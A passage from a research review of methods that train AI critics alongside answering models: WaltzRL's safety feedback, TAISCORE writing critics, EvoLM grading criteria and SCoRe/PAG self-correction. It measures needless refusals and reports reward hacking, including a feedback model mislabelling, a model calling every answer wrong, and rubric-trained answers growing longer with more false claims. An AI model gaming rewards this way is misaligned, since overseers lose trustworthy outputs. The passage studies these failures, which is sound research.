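| Needless refusal, labelled correctly | Still a refusal | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good answer, approved | No revision | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good answer, labelled unsafe | Refusal | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.55 |
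| Needless refusal, labelled unsafe | Helpful answer | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Without the label terms, the feedback model can earn 0.75 for good advice under the wrong label, as in the last row, even though the labels determine whether the conversation model sees the advice. Zhang and colleagues tested the three versions of the reward with the conversation model frozen, and all three improved more answers than they spoiled. The full reward produced the most accurate labels but slightly less useful advice, and the version without label terms produced the least accurate labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that labels users' prompts as harmful or harmless and explains its labels. When part of its reward depended on matching keywords, the model could score well with a label that contradicted its explanation.

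But requiring correct labels also cancels the penalty for spoiling a good answer. Δ is −1 only if the first answer was good, and a feedback model that labeled that answer correctly would have approved it, so there would have been no revision. In the first stage, a false alarm still loses the 0.25 for correct labels. In the second, it earns exactly as much as a correct approval, so the reward itself doesn't discourage needless advice, although a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limits how far this could go. *A²Safe* (2026), a later system for answering questions about images, also trains a critic and a responder jointly and gives positive reward only to feedback that measurably improves the answer. It also counts the computation used for model calls and text.

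WaltzRL's reward compares two answers but doesn't account for why the second is better, so the advice gets credit even if the conversation model would have fixed its answer without it. Some rewards for writing critics also depend on whether the actor followed the advice.

### Two stages, and a shortage of bad answers

Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data consists of 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and 10,000 from OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

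In the first stage, the feedback model trains on half the prompts to learn the format and the labels, while the conversation model stays frozen. In the second stage, both models train on the other half and update at every step. The conversation model trains on a random mix of first answers and revisions.

The first stage is there because the feedback model learns little from a conversation model that already answers well. It can earn the reward for an improvement only when the original answer is bad. Before training, the conversation model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of WildJailbreak's test prompts and needlessly refused 45.3% of OR-Bench's. If the training prompts are similar, a batch of 32 contains 13 or 14 bad answers. When the researchers trained the conversation model alone, both rates fell to about 12–13%, which would leave four bad answers in a batch.

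The labels also become imbalanced. With 28 good answers out of 32, a feedback model that approved everything would be right 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the separate label reward in the second stage to stop the feedback model from learning to approve by default. Tango's verifier had the opposite problem, because most of its solver's early answers were wrong.

### Results against each baseline

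The researchers measured unsafe answers on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. They measured needless refusals on a difficult part of OR-Bench and on FORTRESS's harmless prompts. Lower is better in every column.

| System | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, average of three | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained conversation model | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
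| The same, with a safeguard | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| The same, with a safeguard | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Untrained pair | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Untrained conversation model, advice from the true labels | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| Trained feedback model, frozen conversation model | 11.7% | – | 35.1% | – |
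| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL has the lowest average for both kinds of failure. The safeguard, Llama Guard 4, makes both conversation models safer but raises needless refusals by 4.1 points for the untrained model and 6.3 points for the trained one.

The untrained pair improves both averages, but its advice sometimes makes answers less safe. On StrongREJECT, the conversation model gave no unsafe answers by itself, but 3.8% of its answers were unsafe after advice from the untrained reviewer. In all of these cases, the model changed a safe answer to an unsafe one after receiving the advice.

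To create advice from the true labels, the researchers turned each label into a stock sentence telling the conversation model to avoid unsafe content or to avoid refusing. This worked well on unsafe answers but less well on refusals. They conclude that detailed advice matters, particularly for getting a model to answer a question it has refused. The best evidence is the comparison with the untrained pair, because both systems use the same conversation model. On OR-Bench, the rate of needless refusals was 28.2% with the stock sentences but only 18.3% with the untrained reviewer's written advice, even though the reviewer's labels were often wrong.

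The same comparison gives no sign that safety depends on detailed advice, since the stock sentences left fewer unsafe answers than the untrained pair did. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found something similar for one of two agents. With empty, irrelevant or corrupted feedback, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash followed safety rules more often than with normal feedback but completed fewer tasks. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same changes reduced both rule-following and task completion. A safety score can apparently rise just because a model has become more cautious, so WaltzRL would have benefited from a test with advice written for a different answer, like the one Kim and colleagues ran on their writing critic.

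All the attacks were fixed prompts in English. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to their target, which they note tend to be stronger. An attacker has to get past both models, which should make WaltzRL harder to defeat, but both started as copies of the same Llama model and may share weaknesses.

### How often the advice is needed

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the feedback model recommended a revision 42.6% of the time before training and 6.7% after. AlpacaEval's main score is the share of requests on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Advice from the untrained feedback model lowered this score from 37.2% to 32.2%. After training, advice lowered the conversation model's score only from 35.9% to 35.3%.

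Training had little effect on the conversation model's other abilities, even though the data contained no ordinary requests. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 42.1% to 43.8%. Its MMLU score went from 68.0% to 68.1%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed at 37.0%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 34.8% to 33.8%, a difference of two questions.

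The feedback model still often flagged answers for revision on the prompts it was built for, 48.2% of the time on WildJailbreak and 43.1% on OR-Bench. Its labels matched the judge's for 70.1% of answers on WildJailbreak and 60.6% on OR-Bench. The untrained feedback model had matched the judge slightly more often on OR-Bench, at 63.9%, although it was labeling a different model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues compare the delay to that of a safeguard, which seems to understate it a little. The feedback model has to read every answer and write out its reasoning before approving it, whereas a typical safeguard returns a short label. A revision then adds the time needed to write another full answer.

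### Joint training or a second model?

Without the second stage, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rise from 4.6% to 11.7%, and needless refusals on OR-Bench rise from 9.9% to 35.1%. The researchers take this as evidence for collaborative training, but the second stage is also the only one that trains the conversation model, and it doubles the number of prompts the feedback model trains on. Training the conversation model alone brought needless refusals down to 11.9%, so most of the difference on OR-Bench probably doesn't come from collaboration.

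Training only the feedback model, with the actor frozen, reduced unsafe answers from the untrained pair's 19.4% to 11.7% but nearly doubled needless refusals, from 18.3% to 35.1%. The trained feedback model requested a revision on only 29.9% of OR-Bench answers, while the frozen actor needlessly refused 45.3% of the prompts. The feedback model must therefore have accepted at least a third of those refusals without requesting a revision.

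The conversation model trained alone is a better baseline for the full system. WaltzRL improves on it mainly in safety. Its rate of unsafe answers was 8.6 points lower on WildJailbreak and 16.6 points lower on FORTRESS (6.2% against 22.8%). Its rate of needless refusals was only 2.0 points lower on OR-Bench, which has roughly a thousand prompts, so the gap could be chance. On FORTRESS's harmless prompts, WaltzRL refused slightly more often (5.4% against 5.2%).

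Most of this extra safety seems to come from having a trained reviewer at deployment. In one variant, the conversation model learned only from its first answers, much as if it had trained alone, and never practised using advice. With the feedback model at deployment, this variant averaged 3.7% unsafe answers, the same as the full method. It averaged 8.6% needless refusals, the same as the conversation model trained alone and one percentage point more than the full method. A variant that learned only from revisions did worse on both measures, at 5.8% and 9.2%. Practice with advice therefore added little, although in every variant the feedback model still learned alongside a conversation model that kept changing.

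The label figures support the same conclusion. On WildJailbreak, the trained feedback model asked for revisions of 48.2% of answers and mislabelled 29.9%. Every false alarm is a mislabelled answer, so at least 18.3% of the first answers must have been unsafe by the judge's standard. This assumes that a label counts as accurate only if both parts are right, as in the reward. The conversation model trained alone gave unsafe answers 13.2% of the time. Joint training thus seems to have produced a less safe conversation model and a reviewer that more than compensated for it.

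Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the two models would work together if they were trained separately, but their results allow a rough estimate. The feedback model trained against a frozen partner removed 70% of that partner's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak and about 23% of its needless refusals on OR-Bench. If it did equally well with the conversation model trained alone, the pair would give 4.0% unsafe answers and 9.2% needless refusals, compared with 4.6% and 9.9% for WaltzRL. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the mistakes that remain after the conversation model is trained are likely to be harder to catch. It does show that separate training would be a serious alternative, so the benefit of joint training is unproven without that comparison.

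### A language model supplied the labels

WildGuard labeled which answers were harmful and which were refusals, both in training and in the tests. The "true" labels behind the stock advice also depend on its output. Training could therefore have led the models to produce answers that score well with WildGuard but that a person would reject, and the tests would count those answers as successes. The comparison with the conversation model trained alone is fairer in this respect, because that model was also trained with WildGuard. The safeguard baselines are at a disadvantage because Llama Guard applies a different standard.

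The prompt's source determines whether a refusal counts as needless. Every refusal of an OR-Bench prompt counts as needless, even if a careful person would have hesitated over that prompt.

The reward also doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or useful. The revised answer about password cracking includes a dubious story about a group of hackers known as "forum member". In another example, the conversation model refuses to answer a user who asks about the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. The feedback model advises it to be neutral and drafts a sentence about different perspectives. The revised answer weighs conservation against economic growth but never explains what anyone would gain by downplaying conservation. The researchers present this as a success because the model no longer refuses.

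## Writing and research reports: critics that adapt to the writer

WaltzRL's reward credits advice for any improvement, even one the actor would have made anyway. This is a bigger problem for stories and research reports, which a capable writer can often improve by trying again. These tasks also have no answer key, and no outside check like RLAC's can confirm that a story has a weak ending. Kim and colleagues therefore reward the critic when the text improves because the writer (the actor) followed its critique.

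### Better critiques, little extra benefit

Two initial tests used Qwen and Llama models, without further training, on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench. *WritingBench* (2025) uses a specially trained model to score each text from 1 to 10 against criteria written for that prompt. One test replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the writer the same. The other had a larger model write the revision from the same draft and critique. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rated the critiques and how closely each revision followed them. The table shows the average changes, all on a 10-point scale.

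| Change | Rated quality of the critique | How closely the writer followed it | Gain in the text's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same writer | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger writer, same critique | – | +1.29 | +0.39 |

In one example, the writer had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the writer made most of these changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all at once. The larger critic's critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the writer adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 with the smaller critic.

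The 0.09 gain from larger critics is not negligible, though. It equals 0.9 points on the 100-point scale used for the main results, where some of the paper's own improvements are smaller. A larger writer might have improved the drafts more even without a critique, and the test doesn't control for that, but the ratings show that larger writers followed the same advice more closely.

### TAISCORE

The reward is called TAISCORE, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

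- whether the critique identifies a real and important flaw and gives usable advice
- whether the revision follows that advice
- whether the text improved in the respect that the critique addressed
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the prompt

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The judge writes the four ratings first, so they can influence this score, but no formula links them to it.

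Suppose a critic complains about a story's dialogue, and the writer ignores the complaint but improves the ending. A reward that compares only the two drafts would give the critic full credit. The TAISCORE instructions tell the judge to give a low score in this case, but the judge has to guess why the text improved, because it never sees what the writer would have done without the critique.

### Three rounds of training

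The critic and the writer both start as Qwen3-8B. Each of the three rounds trains the critic and then the writer.

The researchers freeze the writer and train the critic with GRPO, which compares the TAISCOREs of four critiques of each draft. This stage uses 2,000 prompts per round.

The updated critic then comments on drafts for a pool of 3,000 prompts, and the writer revises them. The judge compares each revision with its draft without seeing the critique. The researchers sample 2,000 pairs in which the judge prefers the revision, then use DPO to train the writer to favour the revision over the draft. In the main tests, the writer works without a critic.

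### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers trained separate models for creative writing and for research reports. The last column gives the share of a reference list's key points that a report covers.

| Training | WritingBench | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Writer only, on revisions prompted by an untrained 120B critic | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| 8B critic first, then the writer | 75.96 | 75.21% |
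| Both in turn, for three rounds | 76.72 | 76.14% |

On WritingBench, training the writer with an untrained critic produced 3.08 of the 4.39 points gained, or 70%. Using a trained critic added 0.55 points, and alternating added 0.76. For research reports, the trained critic contributed the most, 1.75 of the 4.21 points gained, and alternating added 0.93.

Even the 3.08 points may not all depend on critiques. The judge selected revisions that it preferred to the drafts, and training on such pairs could help even if the revisions were made without critiques. The paper doesn't include a writer trained that way.

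The effect of training the critic is also hard to isolate, because the trained 8-billion-parameter critic is compared with an untrained one 15 times as large. An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic would have been the natural baseline.

Kim and colleagues also tried two simpler rewards for the critic. Rewarding it only for critiques that looked good gave a WritingBench score of 75.18, slightly below the score with the untrained critic. Rewarding it whenever the revision beat the draft gave 75.63, only 0.33 points below TAISCORE. That second reward had three possible values, so all four critiques of a draft could easily tie, leaving the critic nothing to learn from. TAISCORE's ten levels make ties less likely, so some of its small lead may come from the finer scale rather than from judging what caused the improvement.

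### Is it the adapting critic or the fresh drafts?

The alternating and single-stage systems both used 6,000 prompts for the critic and 6,000 pairs for the writer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the 0.76 points gained from alternating.

But alternating also gave the writer fresher data, because it collected new pairs from the improved writer in each round, while the single-stage system took every pair from the untrained writer. Fresher data can help a great deal even without a critic. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on users' requests. The model scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval when the pairs were collected once at the start, and 81.6% when new answers came from a copy of the model refreshed every ten updates.

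Kim and colleagues refreshed the data only twice after the first batch, so the effect was probably much smaller, but even a small effect could explain a gain of 0.76 points. The alternating system also renewed DPO's frozen reference copy each round, which allowed the writer to change more. Three rounds of DPO with a critic that stopped learning after the first round would have separated these effects from the critic's adaptation.

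### The critic without a trained writer

To test the critic by itself, the researchers froze the writer and had it revise its WritingBench drafts once. The drafts averaged 72.33.

| Advice | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's advice on a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
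| Trained 8B critic | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The mismatched critiques mentioned in the first section are good evidence that the content of the advice matters. Advice from the trained critic added 1.81 points over a second attempt without advice, while advice from the untrained critic added only 0.52.

Training only the critic gives 75.11, close to the 75.41 from training only the writer. The critic-only system writes a draft, a critique and a revision for every request, while the trained writer writes only one text. Kim and colleagues don't report the trained writer's score when it revises using the trained critic's feedback, so we don't know whether the critic is still useful once the writer has learned from it.

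### Critics trained for other writers

If a critic has to suit its writer, one trained with a different writer should help less. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B starting point, each with a different writer, and used them to produce training pairs for the Qwen3-8B writer. That writer scored 74.62 after training on pairs from the critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with pairs from the one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 75.96 with pairs from the one trained with Qwen3-8B.

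Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B critic, which supports matching critics to writers. But the scores also rise with the size of the writer each critic trained with, so a critic may instead learn more from a writer that can carry out good advice. A critic trained with a writer larger than Qwen3-8B would have distinguished the two explanations. The mismatches were also much bigger than the change in one writer over three rounds, so this test is weak evidence of how often a critic needs updating.

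### What human readers preferred

Three university students compared texts for 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written each text. By majority vote, they preferred the alternating system on 36 prompts and the single-stage system on 5, with 8 ties and one prompt without a majority. They also preferred the writer trained with the TAISCORE critic to the one trained with the untrained critic, by 35 to 7.

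These margins are much wider than the automatic scores suggest. They could come from a small improvement in nearly every text, or from a conspicuous habit that readers like, such as more elaborate prose. The vote covers one trained writer per system, so another training run might give a different result. The vote is still the best evidence for alternating, because no model did the judging.

### EvoLM: learning to write the grading criteria

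*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer together with a model that generates grading criteria. This second model reads only the question and lists what a good answer should contain, with a weight for each item, whereas a critic would comment on the answer itself. A small frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the writer's answers against the list, and the score is the writer's reward. The writer and the criteria generator are the same Qwen3-8B model, which is trained for 50 updates in one role, then 50 in the other.

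Good criteria should help the judge tell better answers from worse ones. The reward for a set of criteria c is

R = 0.7 · [ J(better answer, c) − J(worse answer, c) ] + 0.3 · F

where J is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and F is 1 if the criteria have the required format and 0 otherwise. No person labels the answers. The "better" answer is the writer's current one, and the "worse" answer comes from 20 to 100 updates earlier, on the assumption that the writer has improved since then.

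One problem is to find the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the criteria-writing model gave five general criteria of equal weight, such as using a correct method. After training, it put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A small judge can check that far more reliably than it can follow a proof, but the grade now depends on whether the criteria writer solved the problem correctly.

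### Fixed, separately trained and alternating criteria

The table gives the writer's average score on 12 tests, most of them in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. It also gives the writer's score on AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers.

| Source of the criteria | 12 tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fixed | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, fixed | 67.5% | 45.9% |
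| Trained first, then frozen (better of two versions) | 68.3% | 35.1% |
| EvoLM, trained in turn with the writer | 69.3% | 42.2% |

EvoLM's lead over its own model's fixed criteria comes entirely from two programming tests, where it scored 12.5 and 10.1 points higher. On the other ten tests it averaged about 0.2 points lower, and on AlpacaEval it scored below both sets of fixed criteria. These results therefore give little reason to expect EvoLM to produce better essays or stories.

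The system in the third row trains its roles separately, much like the fifth system in the first section. EvoLM beats it by 1.0 point, but the two also chose better and worse answers differently, because EvoLM's method of comparing earlier and later answers requires a writer that changes. Li and colleagues tested two other ways of making pairs under both schedules, and alternating added only 0.6 points with one and 0.3 with the other. Differences this small may be chance, since replacing the judge with larger models moved the average between 66.5% and 69.0% in no clear order. With another model, OLMo-3-7B, EvoLM scored 64.0% and fixed criteria scored 63.9%.

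The usual argument for updating criteria, also made in *EvoRubrics* (2026), is that fixed ones stop separating good answers from bad as the writer improves. Updating them on a fixed schedule doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran EvoLM's schedule and found that by step 1,000 the judge gave every answer in a group the same score in 44% of groups, up from 27–32% earlier. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the writer's average on five tests rose only from 60.8% to 61.0%. Their own system switches to training the criteria when too many groups receive uniformly high scores. It averaged 73.0% on eight tests, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 71.0% for GPT-4.1's fixed criteria.

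### Could both models drift towards the judge's tastes?

EvoLM's way of choosing pairs could reinforce a bias, because nothing in the training loop checks whether later answers are better than earlier ones. Suppose the judge favors answers with headings and the writer starts to use more of them. Later answers then have more headings than earlier ones, so a criterion that favors clear headings distinguishes the two and earns a reward. That criterion then rewards the writer for adding even more headings.

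*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes detecting such drift by scoring the writer's answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and checking whether the gap between their scores widens. A constant bias in either judge wouldn't widen the gap.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with fixed criteria on medical and scientific questions, and had a panel of three stronger models score the answers too. When the weak GPT-4o-mini set the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met early in training, and 65% of those it newly marked as met later. With gpt-oss-120B, the judge that Kim and colleagues used, the rate stayed between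 15% and 21%.

However, an accurate judge didn't solve the problem. When the panel used the criteria, it preferred the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including particular content, and very little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. Criteria that adapt could add the missing penalties or make the imbalance worse, and we can't tell which from this experiment. *EvoRubric* (2026), a related system, keeps a set of fixed criteria alongside the evolving ones, which should at least limit how far the standard can move.

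Some evidence suggests that EvoLM did not drift severely. Its scores held up on tests with known answers, and its criteria also helped Qwen3-8B, a judge it hadn't trained with. Qwen3-8B picked the better answer on a standard test 62.4% of the time with the trained criteria, compared with 39.7% with the untrained model's criteria. Mistral-7B, a judge from another model family, did slightly worse with the trained criteria than with the untrained ones (28.7% against 30.1%), so part of what the criteria writer learned may suit only Qwen judges.

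In Kim and colleagues' scheme, gpt-oss-120B both set the critic's reward and chose the writer's training pairs, so the critic and writer could drift in the same direction. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the comparisons that neither model scored as a tie. But those revisions came from the critic and writer before training, when neither could have learned to exploit the judge.

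Other models did the final scoring. According to *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), WritingBench's evaluator agrees with people 83% of the time, which leaves room for error when the differences are below one point. The students' votes make it unlikely that the writing improved only by the judge's standards. No one ran a similar vote on the research reports, where false claims are harder for readers to notice. The share of reference points that the reports contradicted fell slightly, from 1.15% to 1.03%, but that measure misses false claims about anything outside the reference list.

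## One model that answers and corrects itself

EvoLM's writer and its criteria generator are the same model with different prompts, and so are the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. A single model can also be both actor and critic, solving a problem under one prompt and checking or revising its solution under another. Both roles use the same weights, so training one also changes the other.

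### Why prompting alone often failed

Early papers reported that models reasoned better when prompted to review their work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains depended on outside help. Without that help, two rounds of reviewing an answer and answering again lowered GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

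The earlier experiments used the answer key to stop the exchange as soon as the model was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that was told its answer was wrong and then guessed up to twice among the remaining options would reach about 88%.

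Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also argued that any gain from revision should be compared with the gain from a vote over the same number of independent answers. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other for two rounds, they produced nine answers per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

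### Why recorded corrections don't teach it

The first major success came from reinforcement learning. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections. One version, STaR, used exchanges in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The table gives results on MATH500, where the last two columns are shares of all problems.

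| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

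One reason fine-tuning fails is that the training examples contain the errors of the model that generated them, while the errors of the model being trained change as it learns. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones.

The second problem is that the model can learn to make no real change to its first answer. In the last Pair-SFT version, the second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

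Reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts fixes only the first problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those it gave before this training. The first attempts therefore keep their flaws, and the model can increase its reward only by changing its answer on the second attempt.

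The second stage rewards both attempts. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With an invented α of 2, the second attempt earns the following:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Second attempt's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
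| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

Repeating a right answer still receives a reward, but a much smaller one than a repair, and a capitulation now receives a penalty. A later method, *ReCrit* (2026), weights these four outcomes separately, so a designer can change the penalty for capitulation without changing the reward for repairs.

On MATH500, SCoRe's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, a net gain of 22 problems. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. The untrained model changed 30% of its right first answers to wrong ones (15.8% of all problems), while SCoRe changed about 2% (1.4% of all problems).

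So SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The effect of revising improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4, and fewer capitulations account for 14.4 of those points. Self-Refine, which changes only the prompts, achieved some of this improvement without training. It cut capitulations to 4.2% of problems and the loss from revising to 1.0 point, so SCoRe's improvement over Self-Refine is 5.4 points.

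The gain from revising was larger for code. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Before this training, the model went from 53.7% to 56.7%. A model trained with Pair-SFT was almost as good as one trained with SCoRe at fixing programs another model wrote (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own.

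In SCoRe, the model rewrites its solution without ever writing a critique, so there is no critic in the sense used for ACC-Collab or DPSDP. The instruction to rewrite says that there might be an error, but not whether there is one. One published problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first solution, the model multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 and gives the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24 and correctly answers 3, but it doesn't mention what went wrong in the first.

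### What learning to revise adds

Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on first attempts alone and removed parts of SCoRe one at a time. They tried to keep the number of samples and updates the same across these runs.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| First attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
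| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |

A developer who trained only first attempts would use the first answer, which scores 61.8%, compared with 64.4% for the model that learned to revise. Learning to revise therefore added 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but the model has to write two solutions for each answer. The advantage disappears without the first stage and shrinks to 0.8 points without the bonus.

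SCoRe passes the test that Huang and colleagues proposed. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over first attempts alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 first attempts and their 16 revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

### S²R and PAG: writing out a check

Later methods train the model to judge its answer explicitly before deciding whether to revise it. In *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model solves the problem, writes a check that ends in a verdict, and tries again if the verdict is "incorrect". It first learns this pattern by imitating 3,100 to 4,600 examples, depending on the model, and then trains with reinforcement learning.

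Ma and colleagues compared two rewards. One depends only on whether the last answer is right. The other grades every solution against the answer key and every check by whether its verdict is correct. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| Imitation | 36.7% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
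| Imitation, then reward for the last answer | 40.3% | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for every step | 38.2% | 44.2% | 62.0% |

Rewarding the checks directly gave no clear benefit. For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from imitation. The comparison also lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer the same questions without checking. The nearest substitute is SimpleRL, a separate project that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on different data. It reported 82.4% on MATH500, compared with 84.4% for S²R, a difference of ten problems.

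Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, did run that control. Their model answers, checks its answer and revises it only if the check finds an error. Correct answers and correct verdicts each get a reward of 1, and revisions get a bonus like SCoRe's. The table gives first-attempt and final accuracy, on MATH500 for the first two models and averaged over four mathematics tests for the third.

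| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2%, 52.4% | 28.7%, 26.6% | 32.7%, 32.8% |
| One attempt | 61.6%, 62.4% | 32.4%, 32.4% | 34.7%, 35.5% |
| Two attempts, no check | 62.1%, 64.0% | 33.3%, 35.4% | 35.8%, 36.9% |
| SCoRe, rebuilt by PAG's researchers | 61.9%, 63.9% | 32.0%, 35.2% | 34.8%, 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2%, 65.2% | 35.1%, 36.7% | 36.3%, 38.3% |

PAG's final answers scored 3.6 to 4.3 points higher than those of the model trained to answer in one attempt, and its first attempts scored 0.6 to 2.7 points higher. These scores are averages over 32 samples per problem, so they are less noisy than scores from a single run. However, PAG also generates more text per problem during training than the one-attempt model does.

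The rebuilt SCoRe barely outperformed ordinary two-attempt training, the method it was designed to improve on. The original code isn't public, so the small gain may be due to a flaw in the reconstruction.

Each message has to be rewarded separately. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later answers count towards the reward for the check, the model began to call every answer wrong. An objection leads to another attempt, which can earn reward, so the model gained from objecting whether or not the answer was right.

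After training, the 7-billion-parameter model approved 94.2% of its right answers on MATH500 and caught 76.4% of its wrong ones. Overall, 90.7% of its verdicts were correct, up from 47.5% before training. The untrained model would have scored about 76% by approving everything. Many of its checks therefore probably contained no usable verdict, and part of the gain came from learning the format.

The trained model was better at finding errors than fixing them. It got 80.3% of problems right on the first attempt, and its checks caught errors on about 15% of all problems, but revision raised accuracy by only 2.0 points. The model repaired at most 44% of the errors it caught, even assuming that every false alarm led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If none did, it repaired only 13%.

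### ICRL: learning from a critique, then working without it

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to act as both a solver and a critic that writes advice. When the solver fails, the critic comments on the failed attempt and the solver tries again. The solver receives a reward for completing the task. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. If it fails, the critic's reward is the change in the solver's score, which can be nonzero only on tasks that give partial credit.

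The aim is for the solver to succeed without advice, so training treats each revised attempt as if the solver had written it without the critique. It multiplies the update for each token by

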